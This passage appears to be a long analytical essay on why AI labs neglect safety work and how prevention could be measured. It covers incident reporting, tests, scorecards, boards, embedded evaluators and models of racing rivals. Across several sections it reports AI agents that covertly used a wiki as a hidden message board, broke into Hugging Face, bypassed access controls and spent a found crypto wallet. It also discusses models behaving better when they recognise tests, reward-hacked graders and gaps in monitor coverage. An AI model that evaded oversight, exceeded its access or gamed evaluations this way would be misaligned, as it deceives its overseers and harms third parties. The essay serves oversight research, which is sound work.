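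OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of the decision. Before a launch, the company tested a model on standard sets of questions, checked its safety, and had experts talk to it at length. It also ran an A/B test, giving the model to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with those to the existing version. The update generally did well on the question sets, and the users seemed to like it. Some of the experts disliked the change in tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

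OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for a while. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception and invented facts, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch.

The users' approval was also weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and used the same kind of ratings in its A/B tests. These ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the update could have done well in the tests by being agreeable.

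OpenAI says it launched the update because of positive signals from users, and that this was "the wrong call". But if it had sided with its testers, it would have held back a popular update because of a feeling, and nobody could have shown afterwards that they were right.

OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an early trial phase for volunteers. Its decision in 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor alignment tests is consistent with that promise, though by then the company had also been through the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI could correct the GPT-4o mistake within days because users noticed it almost immediately, but it would get no such feedback about a precaution against a rare disaster.

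### How pressure for output wears out prevention

A lab can neglect prevention without deciding to. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) explains how this happens in ordinary companies. The title quotes an engineer at a car company.

In their model, a team's output depends on the hours it works and its capability, meaning how much it gets done per hour. Capability builds slowly through maintenance, training and better methods, and decays without them. When output falls short of a target, managers press people to work harder. People first cut breaks and stay late. When they have no more hours to give, they take time from improvement, for example by skipping maintenance or documentation.

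Output then rises, because capability takes a while to decay. When output later falls, managers see a new shortfall and press harder, and people cut improvement work again. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

Suppose each member of a lab's testing team spends 32 hours a week running tests and eight hours improving the team's tools. The tools lose 5% of their effectiveness each month, and the eight hours exactly make up for that. If the team moves six of those eight hours to running tests to meet a deadline, it immediately completes 19% more tests. But the remaining two hours restore only a quarter as much as before, so the tools get steadily worse. After five months the team completes fewer tests than it did originally, and after a year it completes 22% fewer, despite spending more time on them.

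Managers can misread the early rise in output. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who needs six more hours of productive work per person each week. Workers find two by wasting less time and four by spending less time on improvement. The manager sees only the total, and so overestimates the benefit of the pressure by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the manager is likely to blame the workers and press them again.

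Workers make this worse by hiding their shortcuts. Engineers at one firm called the weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone overstated their progress and hoped that someone else's defects would be found first. Companies in the trap also promote people who rescue troubled projects, and those people then promote others like themselves. Investing in improvement lowers output for a while, which can look like failure.

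The evidence comes from more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as cars, semiconductors and oil. They make the mechanism believable but can't show how common it is. The curves of rising and falling output come from simulations of a hypothetical process. *The Capability Trap*, a later conference paper, extends the idea to a fatal bridge collapse in Minneapolis and to American health care.

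The trap is likely to be more dangerous in frontier labs for two reasons. First, Repenning and Sterman note that improvements wear out faster in organisations whose products and people change quickly, and a lab replaces its models every few months. METR's hardest software tasks, for instance, had become too easy to measure the limits of Claude Mythos 5. Second, improving a complex process such as product development can take several years, much longer than the time between models.

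A lab that neglects its monitoring can keep releasing better models on time until there is an accident. Its managers don't get the warning that factory managers get when neglected machines eventually produce fewer good parts.

Labs can still choose prevention over visible gains. Anthropic accepted slower product work in 2026 when it moved engineers to security and paused new features. But it did so under pressure from increasingly dangerous models, and a lab would find the same sacrifice harder to justify in a year when nothing had gone wrong.

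### Near misses that look like successes

A near miss reveals a danger before anyone gets hurt, but people often take it as a sign of safety. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager. Everyone read about the same decisions, but the mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and escaped failure by luck in a third.

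A 2011 Harvard Business Review article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen described a scenario in which the manager of an unmanned spacecraft, under time pressure, skipped a peer review and did not investigate a possible design flaw. In the near-miss version, the flaw caused a problem after launch, but the craft could still send data because the sun happened to be in the right position.

Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the manager whose mission failed. The decisions were equally careless in all three versions, so participants were judging the result. The sample included people who worked on space missions, so professional experience doesn't seem to protect much against this.

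In further experiments, Dillon and Tinsley found that people who knew about an earlier near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but they didn't necessarily think failure had become less likely. A few lucky escapes could be a legitimate reason to lower an estimate of risk, but people who take more risk without changing their estimate are not simply learning from the evidence.

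The details of a near miss affect how people respond. In the first experiment of Dillon and Tinsley's *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015), participants responding to a hurricane threat were less likely to protect themselves if they had heard about an earlier near miss that did no harm. Those who had heard about one with obvious bad consequences did not become complacent in this way. Similarly, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin warn, in an abstract quoted in Schneier's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), that people underestimate danger when they see a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened has the opposite effect.

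OpenAI's conduct in the summer of 2026 fits this pattern. In June its staff found agents using the hidden message board but let the test continue. The company stopped training only after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. The experiments can't prove that staff let the test continue because they felt safe, since OpenAI has given a different reason, which is that the behaviour did not fit its usual categories of incident. The participants also judged imaginary cases by themselves, whereas a lab's staff can consult colleagues and look at logs.

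Leaders can change how people treat near misses. BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* describes Madsen's research on NASA's records of near misses. The agency recorded them better, and learned more from them, when its leaders emphasised safety and the importance of the project. NASA was reporting few near misses when it launched the space shuttle Columbia, which broke apart in 2003 after foam debris damaged its wing. The records show an association, and other things at the agency may have changed at the same times.

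### What a board can see and stop

Directors see a lab's revenue every quarter, but most of what they know about its safety comes from the executives whose decisions they are supposed to check. Helen Toner was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in November 2022. She said on The TED AI Show podcast in 2024 that the board had no advance notice and learned of the launch from Twitter.

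OpenAI has since strengthened its oversight. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee that can, with the full board, delay a release over safety concerns. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Under an October 2025 agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can require safeguards or halt a release. The agreement also requires directors to consider only the company's mission when they decide safety and security questions, so they can't weigh a precaution against shareholders' profits.

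The committee is better placed to stop a dangerous model than to notice a problem that managers consider minor. OpenAI thought the sycophantic update would be "fairly subtle" and didn't announce it in advance. A committee that hears about major releases might never have discussed it. In 2026, the executives handling the July failure had not heard about the agents' message board, so they could not have told directors about it.

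Outsiders can't tell how often the committee uses its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that it could ask for delays, but would not say whether it had ever halted a release or required changes. The committee has a good reason to keep its discussions confidential, since executives might otherwise hide problems from it. But confidentiality also means directors get no public credit for a delay that worked.

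Directors also take a risk when they use a formal power. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. His return showed directors that employees and investors could overturn a decision they disliked. That dispute was over whether Altman had been candid with the board, and a decision to postpone one model would probably provoke less resistance.

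At Anthropic, the strongest outside check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can generally elect a majority of the board. According to Anthropic, the trust can also remove those directors, but its shares carry no vote on other stockholder matters. The trust is supposed to include expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. It could replace directors if it thought the board was reckless, but that would be a clumsy way to get, for example, two more weeks of testing. Anthropic's safety policy involves the trust in release decisions only in some cases.

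Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can overrule the trust if employees support them, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The company's restraint therefore depends heavily on what its founders believe. This need not make the company less cautious, because the founders may be more worried about AI than an ordinary board would be.

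Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation allows it to put safety ahead of profit, but under Delaware law, only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to enforce its duty to the people its conduct affects. Someone harmed by a rushed release cannot use that duty to challenge the board, so the law protects directors who choose caution more than it requires directors to be cautious.

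### What investors can read in a prospectus

Anthropic (2026) says it sent regulators a confidential draft of its prospectus on 1 June. It published a version 21 weeks later, and in between it paused some of its training for several weeks. OpenAI's filing in June was also confidential, so Anthropic's prospectus is the better source on what public investors can learn about a frontier lab.

Its most precise figures describe growth. They include revenue, spending on computing for future models and how much code each engineer contributes. An investor can compare each figure with next year's or a rival's.

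Safety has no comparable figure. American accounting rules require companies to report research and development spending, but not to list safety research separately. The clearest numbers on what the labs gave up for caution in 2026, such as OpenAI's estimate of 20% for monitoring, came from company posts, essays and interviews.

Safety spending can look like poor management. Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving its models to customers in the first half of the year. Adding monitoring that raised this cost by 20% would require another $480 million, or about 3% of its revenue. Investors would see a lower profit margin but not the attacks that the monitoring had prevented.

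Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic downplayed both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety. In his view, the company wanted to claim a grand mission while sounding as normal as possible. A prospectus must warn investors about serious risks, but a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to advertise how much revenue it might give up for safety, even if it fully intends to give it up.

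Investors react to growth. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's value as implied by prediction markets fell by about 4% when its slower third-quarter growth became public. He thinks it would have fallen further if people had not already known that the company was having a difficult summer. For a company worth an illustrative $1 trillion, 4% is $40 billion, about 18 times the most that Anthropic's pretraining delay could have wasted in computing.

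This comparison shows why executives might fear a slow quarter more than the direct cost of a delay. It doesn't show that investors punish caution itself, because investors may have worried that customers preferred OpenAI's models. A delay shared by both companies would not create that worry.

### How voters treat prevention

Governments face the same problem with floods and storms, and economists have much better data on them. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) studied American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, county by county. The researchers compared changes in the vote for the president's party with changes in federal spending on disaster relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and on preparedness, such as flood protection. They adjusted for lasting differences between counties, national conditions in each election and the party's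 previous result.

Voters rewarded disaster relief, but preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county increased the vote share of the president's party there by about 0.77 percentage points. The party needed about $27,000 of relief to win one extra vote.

Preparedness was nevertheless worth far more than it cost. Healy and Malhotra estimate that raising preparedness spending by 1% reduced later damage by about 0.105%. The increase cost about $6.7 million and prevented about $49.4 million of damage, so each dollar saved about $7.37 within one four-year election cycle. Including later savings, adjusted for interest and for flood defences wearing out, raises the total to about $15 per dollar. From 1985 to 2004, however, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness.

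The regression's margin of error around the $7.37 figure runs from about $1.60 to $13, though even the low end would repay the cost. The figure is also an average over projects the government chose to fund, and Healy and Malhotra acknowledge that the next project might save less.

Healy and Malhotra found that voters ignored disaster preparedness and rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals. Voters gave no credit for collective relief such as clearing debris, even though people can easily see it. They may therefore have ignored preparedness because it benefits everyone instead of giving them money directly. Healy and Malhotra also list the invisibility of prevented disasters as a possible explanation, but their data support it less clearly.

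The benefits of safety work at an AI lab are both hard to see and shared by everyone. If prevention goes unrewarded because its benefits are shared, better evidence about prevented disasters would help less than one might hope. The study is about presidents, and voters cannot remove a lab's chief executive, so it bears most directly on whether politicians gain anything by requiring labs to be careful.

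Other researchers are more optimistic about voters. WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021) describes research that attributes opposition to preparedness to missing information and misconceptions about its benefits, which governments could correct. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises a 2022 paper concluding that legislators underestimate public interest in preparedness. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports broad support for prevention in both parties and suggests that people can work out its value from their own lives without knowing the statistics.

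These findings don't necessarily contradict Healy and Malhotra. Someone can sincerely support flood defences and still vote based on the economy, or not know which politician funded the defences.

Polls on AI also show strong support for caution. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, surveyed more than 3,000 American adults in the spring of 2025. 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, and 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. Support for keeping the rules was 88% among Democrats and 79% among Republicans. In a survey of 2,000 adults that autumn by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, 64% said that nobody should build superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or that nobody should ever build it.

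Both polls predate the incidents and pauses of 2026. The Future of Life Institute also has an interest in the answer, and Gallup's question combined AI safety with data security, which people may value for more familiar reasons. But the margin in Gallup's poll is too wide for wording alone to explain, and suggests that many people value precautions whose benefits they will never see. Neither poll shows how much people would give up for slower AI, or whether they would vote against a politician who refused to require it.

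## What can be measured in place of disasters that did not happen

A lab can count smaller events that might have led to a disaster, even though it can't count the disasters it prevented. Aviation has the best-known system for this. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. A pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway can write to NASA, whose analysts remove identifying details before adding the report to a public database. The FAA doesn't use the reports to punish people, unless they concern accidents or crimes. It generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days.

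NASA has received more than two million aviation safety reports. They are good evidence of how things go wrong, such as when a controller confuses two similar call signs. NASA warns that they can't show how often things go wrong, because people choose whether to report.

### OpenAI's published incidents

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It lists seven choices in designing them, including who sends and receives the reports, whether senders stay anonymous and what happens afterwards. In aviation, people report their mistakes to an agency that neither employs nor punishes them, whereas OpenAI investigates misbehaviour by its own AI agents and decides what to publish.

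OpenAI had published 19 cases by 16 October 2026, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). In one, an agent bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data, after repeatedly questioning in its written reasoning whether this was ethical. An automated grader then marked some of its answers correct. Training reinforces answers that a grader accepts, so grading like this can teach a model to bypass access controls again. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and now monitors all its reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic.

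A single detailed case like this can reveal a weakness that a lab can fix. Such a case requires good records, and *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends rules for what developers should keep for investigators and what they should report.

The total of 19 is much less informative. Most of the incidents date from May and June, and OpenAI took months to find or disclose them. In one, during a test on 26 June, a model spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet it had found, and OpenAI didn't learn of it until September. Recent months will therefore look safer than they were, because the lab hasn't yet found all their incidents.

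The total also depends on what OpenAI considers worth publishing. From mid-May its agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used as a message board. OpenAI did not disclose the incident because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, lists the wiki takeover and the attack on Hugging Face as a single entry in its incident monitor (*OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki*, 2026). The takeover could therefore count as no incidents, as part of one, or as thousands if each edit is counted separately. Six independent investigators later found that the agents had used ten more websites, ITPro reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought*.

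OpenAI conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for disclosure, and in September it published six cases under a new framework. It also began introducing an internal process for reporting safety issues, as Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). If staff trust that reporting won't harm them, this process could provide some of the kind of information that aviation gets from pilots' reports.

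Comparing labs by their incident counts would be a mistake. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases of agents knowingly acting against their users' intentions. Of the 24 that came from public sources, 21 were from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. The gap arose because Anthropic had described more incidents in enough detail to include, not necessarily because its agents behaved worse. METR also says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies never caught or never reported.

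### If reported incidents double

Suppose a lab reports 20 serious incidents one year and 40 the next. The number of reports equals the number of tasks agents perform, multiplied by the rate of incidents per task and the share of incidents the lab finds and reports. The figures below are invented, and each of the last four rows explains the doubling equally well.

| | Agent tasks | Incidents per 100,000 tasks | Share reported | Actual incidents | Reported incidents |
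|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10 million | 1 | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| More dangerous agents | 10 million | 2 | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| More use | 20 million | 1 | 20% | 200 | 40 |
| Better detection | 10 million | 1 | 40% | 100 | 40 |
| Safer agents, much more use | 40 million | 0.5 | 20% | 200 | 40 |

The most useful denominator is the number of agent tasks. If reports doubled only because agents were used more, the lab still has two reports per million tasks, as it did last year. If agents became safer but did four times as much work, it has one report per million. Someone deciding how far to trust an agent needs this rate. The public also needs the total, because in the last row actual incidents doubled even though each task became half as risky.

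The lab can't tell more dangerous agents from better detection by dividing reports by tasks, because both produce four reports per million tasks. To separate the two, it has to know what share of incidents it catches, which it can estimate by planting violations. If testers secretly stage 50 harmless violations and the monitors catch 20, the detection rate is about 40%, so 40 reports imply about 100 real incidents. With only 50 trials, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 28% to 54%, which would mean about 75 to 145 incidents. The estimate also assumes that real incidents are as easy to catch as staged ones.

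A lab can also compare two ways of finding incidents. According to AINews, OpenAI's internal monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others they had missed. This is encouraging, but an agent that can fool employees may also fool the monitor. The monitor had also never raised an alert at its highest level of severity. That is reassuring only about the work it covered, and OpenAI's monitors did not cover the tests that led to the Hugging Face breach.

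The lab also needs to sort the tasks by what the agent can do. If it counted a million customer-service replies together with a thousand hacking tests, the incident rate would look tiny.

Researchers seldom have such figures for the industry as a whole. OraCore's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a study of more than 180,000 transcripts that users had shared on X. The study found 698 credible cases of scheming or similar behaviour, and a fivefold rise in six months. Reported cases grew faster than general discussion of AI misbehaviour, so more talk doesn't fully explain the rise. But the researchers couldn't divide by the number of tasks agents had performed, and new agent software came out during the same period, so greater use could account for much of the rise.

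### Tests of ability and behaviour

A test can produce evidence before anything goes wrong. *Evaluation Awareness*, an explainer from the policy think tank IAPS, distinguishes tests of what a model can do, such as finding a software flaw, from tests of what it tends to do, such as resisting shutdown.

Passing an ability test shows that a model has the ability, but failing is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the tester may not have tried hard enough. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, then recalculated it as about 0.72 after giving the model several attempts, according to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. An increase of this size isn't surprising, because a model with a 15% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight, if the attempts are independent.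 Someone trying to misuse the model can usually make several attempts too.

Behaviour tests have a different weakness, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. A model might misbehave in 5% of situations it believes are real and never in those it believes are tests. If it recognises 80% of tests, the lab will observe misbehaviour in 1% of them. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 96% of tests, the observed rate will fall to 0.2%, a fivefold improvement with no change in how the model behaves in real use.

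It helps to report how often the model seemed to recognise the test, but a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Evidence from real use is another check. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes an OpenAI method in which a reasoning model examines users' responses for signs of AI failures. This can find problems nobody thought to test for, but only after users have encountered them, and a user who never notices a deception won't react to it.

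Scores from different companies are hard to compare. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* argues that inconsistent methods make them misleading and that third parties should do the measuring. An easier improvement is for companies to publish their methods, which readers need in order to interpret the scores, as DeepMind's two scores show. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three of the most detailed model reports against a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a standard format for reporting the background and design choices behind any evaluation.

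### How a measure decays

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once a government uses it for control. Safety metrics also tend to become unreliable once a lab rewards people or models for scoring well on them.

A model's score on a safety test can overstate how safe it is even if nobody cheats. Suppose a lab trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best score on an alignment test. If half the variation in scores reflects real differences in behaviour and half reflects quirks of the test, about half of the winner's advantage over the average version will disappear on a fresh test. The lab has still picked a better model than average, but part of the model's high score came from suiting that particular test.

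Training on the test makes this worse. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the *International AI Safety Report*, suspects something similar was behind the Hugging Face breach. He writes on his blog that when a scoring program misses cheating, it still rewards the model, which makes the model more likely to cheat the same way again.

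People also adapt. If a manager's bonus depends on having few incidents, staff can call an escape from a test environment a "configuration problem". The aviation system avoids some of this by rewarding people for reporting incidents rather than for having none.

A lab can slow the decay by setting aside some tests that it doesn't use to train models or choose between versions, and by replacing them regularly. This costs money and makes it harder to compare results from year to year. An outside group is better suited to keep these tests than the team whose launch depends on them.

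### Counts of blocked misuse

Blocked attacks look like the closest thing to a count of averted disasters. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted more than 40 networks of abusive users since February 2024. The following month Anthropic said it had stopped a Chinese state-sponsored group that had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations. Such reports help defenders because they describe what attackers do.

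The totals are a poor measure of safety. The number of accounts a lab bans can rise because more people attempt misuse or because the lab looks harder for it, and the number excludes attempts that succeed unnoticed. Bengio and colleagues found that harms such as AI-assisted scams were well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they were remained limited.

Automatic filters produce bigger numbers that are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's researchers reported that their improved classifiers wrongly refuse 0.05% of ordinary requests. If a filter with that error rate also caught 90% of dangerous requests, and 1,000 out of 100 million requests were dangerous, it would block about 50,000 harmless requests and 900 dangerous ones. Fewer than 2% of the blocked requests would be dangerous. If the number of dangerous requests doubled, the total blocked would rise from about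 50,900 to 51,800, a change that would probably go unnoticed.

Even a correct block doesn't prove that a disaster was averted. The user might have failed anyway, or might have got the same help from an open-weight model. The share of planted attacks that the filter stops is a more useful measure, because the testers know how many they planted. It still doesn't measure how many real attackers there are.

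### Risk reports and safety cases

A safety case is an argument that a lab's precautions are sufficient for the model it is about to use, which a count can't show. The developer might claim that the model can't sabotage the company's research, and support this with evidence that the model lacks certain skills, that monitors read all its work and that those monitors caught most planted violations. Outsiders can try to disprove each part of the argument.

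Anthropic's risk reports are close to this form, and METR's reviews show what a critical reader can add. In May, METR (2026) published its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about catastrophic risk. One weakness was a staff survey. METR considered changes to the report in a second version of its review, and expected Anthropic to add them to the public report.

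The next review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), produced a narrower disagreement. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A director can act on a disagreement this specific, for example by asking which evidence would settle it and whether the company is ready if METR is right.

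A safety case is limited by the dangers it lists. A lab that doesn't think of agents cooperating through a message board won't include evidence against it. Most company claims are also too vague to test. Cotra points out that labs don't generally make structured, standardised claims about risk that someone could verify or falsify. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside assessments around such claims.

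### Outside scorecards

Scorecards reduce many documents to a grade. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators, which each expert could weight as they saw fit. Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 on a scale where a C is 2.0), ahead of OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01), which both got Cs. No company scored above a D+ for preparing for existential risks.

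The index is useful for comparing what companies have promised and published. Most of its indicators stay the same from one edition to the next, so readers can see when a company withdraws a commitment. The July 2026 edition noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally.

The grades deserve less attention. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, missing the higher grade by only 0.02 points. It came first in risk assessment because of its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers. The evidence for that judgement ended on 3 June, when OpenAI's agents had been using their hidden message board for three weeks. Less than six weeks later, the agents broke into Hugging Face. The reviewers couldn't have known, because they were judging the company's published practices and its answers to a survey.

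*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter scoring system, with 65 weighted criteria for the frameworks of 12 companies. Set criteria make it easier to see why a company scored badly, but also easier for the company to improve its score by rewriting the document without changing how it tests a model.

### Evaluators inside the lab

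Most of these measures depend on information the lab hands over. Amodei has acknowledged that companies choose what to include in their reports. His main remedy is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors that bank regulators sometimes place among a bank's employees.

An embedded evaluator can check things that tests of a finished model would not reveal, such as whether monitors cover every internal use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do embedded evaluation, but the dates support the argument.

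Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

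The results appeared three weeks later in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable when a lab's research methods are dangerous to spread, but the redactions mean that outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. Redaction on this scale isn't inevitable. METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR reported no important redactions beyond those it noted in the text.

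Some critics don't trust METR's judgement. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it isn't one, because METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts lab staff. Mills reports wider concern that evaluators and AI researchers share a pool of funders. METR also acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them.

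METR's record partly rebuts this criticism. It found fault with Anthropic's February report and publicly disagreed about the threshold in November, after its staff had moved in. But outsiders cannot see any criticisms that METR softened or never made. Using several evaluators with different backgrounds would help, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, and the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture has its own conflict of interest as a commercial partner of Anthropic.

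The objection about authority is harder to answer, because a lab can withdraw voluntary access, whereas a bank can't refuse to admit its supervisors. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. An evaluator with voluntary access can still verify a great deal, provided the public learns when that access is withdrawn.

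### One page for a board

A short report to directors could leave out the number of blocked requests and the company's grade on a scorecard. These five entries would be harder to misread:

| Entry | Figures on the page | Question for management |
|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents and near misses | Number per million agent tasks, by the month they happened and the kind of access the agent had; days until discovery; who found them | Why did an outsider find this one before we did? |
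| Monitoring | Share of agent work that monitors cover, including internal tests; share of planted violations they caught | What is running without a monitor, and who approved that? |
| Test results | Results on tests kept out of training, with the number of attempts and how often the model appeared to recognise the test | Did the model improve, or did it get better at spotting tests? |
| Safety case | The few claims on which the decision to use or release the model depends, with the weakest evidence for each | What result would make us stop? |
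| Outside evaluators | Their disagreements with management, the access they were denied and the tests they had no time to run | May we see what the company redacted? |

Directors can read the evidence that is redacted for the public, so the answer to the last question should always be yes. The page should also use the same definitions every quarter, with a note whenever management changes one.

At the end of June 2026, such a page might have listed no critical incidents at OpenAI, because the company had not yet discovered most of them. But directors would have seen from the second entry that no monitor was reading the agents' reasoning in the company's hacking tests, three weeks before OpenAI learned what those agents had done.

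## What would let rival labs slow down together

A lab can know exactly how dangerous its agents are and still develop them at full speed, because it expects its rivals to do the same. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh work out when two such firms could slow down without a government making them. The firms in their model can speed up, slow down or pause at any time and react to each other, whereas teams in the Armstrong model choose their safety level only once.

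### When two firms can pace each other

Each firm picks a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. Pacing means both firms stay at the threshold by advancing at speed g.

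A firm's profit grows at rate α for each unit of its own progress and shrinks at rate β for each unit of its rival's. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is one half and the discount rate is 3 per period. The periods have no fixed length. Suppose both firms start level, exactly at the threshold:

- If both pace, profits grow at 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per period. With a discount rate of 3, that is worth 1/(3 − 0.5), or 0.40 per unit of current profit.
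- If both race, profits grow at 1 per period, but the risk of disaster works like extra discounting. With a constant hazard of λ per period, racing is worth 1/(3 − 1 + λ).

Joint pacing and joint racing are equally good when λ is 0.5. In general, joint pacing is at least as good when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the profit growth that both firms give up by slowing down together. If the hazard rises along the way, Fudenberg and Koh use the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make racing worth the same as it is under the rising one.

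This comparison also determines whether the firms can sustain pacing. A firm that races forever gets at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever its rival does, so either firm will break away if that payoff is higher than the payoff from pacing. If it is lower, each firm can deter the other from racing by threatening to race in response.

Racing can be stable too, because a lab loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down with its rival. A leader that slows to speed g while its rival keeps racing loses (1 − g)α of growth, with no offsetting gain from the rival. That loss is 1 in the example, so the leader benefits from slowing down alone only if the effective hazard is above 1.

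| Effective hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing only |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing only |

At a hazard of 0.9, both firms would prefer to pace, but neither can bring that about alone. In an example from Fudenberg and Koh, a firm with a small lead slows down, but its rival does not. Once the rival catches up, the firm has to race again, and it earns about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. These firms don't need to be paid to slow down, but each needs a reason to believe that the other will.

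At a hazard of 0.3, belief alone isn't enough to make the firms slow down together, and something also has to make speed less profitable. That hazard means a 26% chance of disaster in the first period, but the firms treat it as low because a disaster costs them only their profits. If they also had to bear the public's losses, they could sustain pacing at lower levels of risk.

Faster safety research also helps, because the firms then give up less speed by staying at the threshold. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, they can sustain pacing at any hazard above 0.25, which includes the first row of the table. Starting late makes pacing harder. Models already above the threshold stay dangerous during a pause until safety catches up, and the longer that takes, the less attractive waiting is. At a constant hazard of 0.9, two level firms would wait only about an eighth of a period before they preferred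 to race. Nobody has estimated these quantities for real labs, so we don't know which row Anthropic and OpenAI are in.

### Models that a rival cannot see

A threat to race deters a rival only if the firm making it would notice that the rival had sped up. If each firm sees the other's models only after a lag, when they come out, one firm could race in secret while the other kept pacing. The other would eventually find out and race too, but the first firm would keep the lead it had built.

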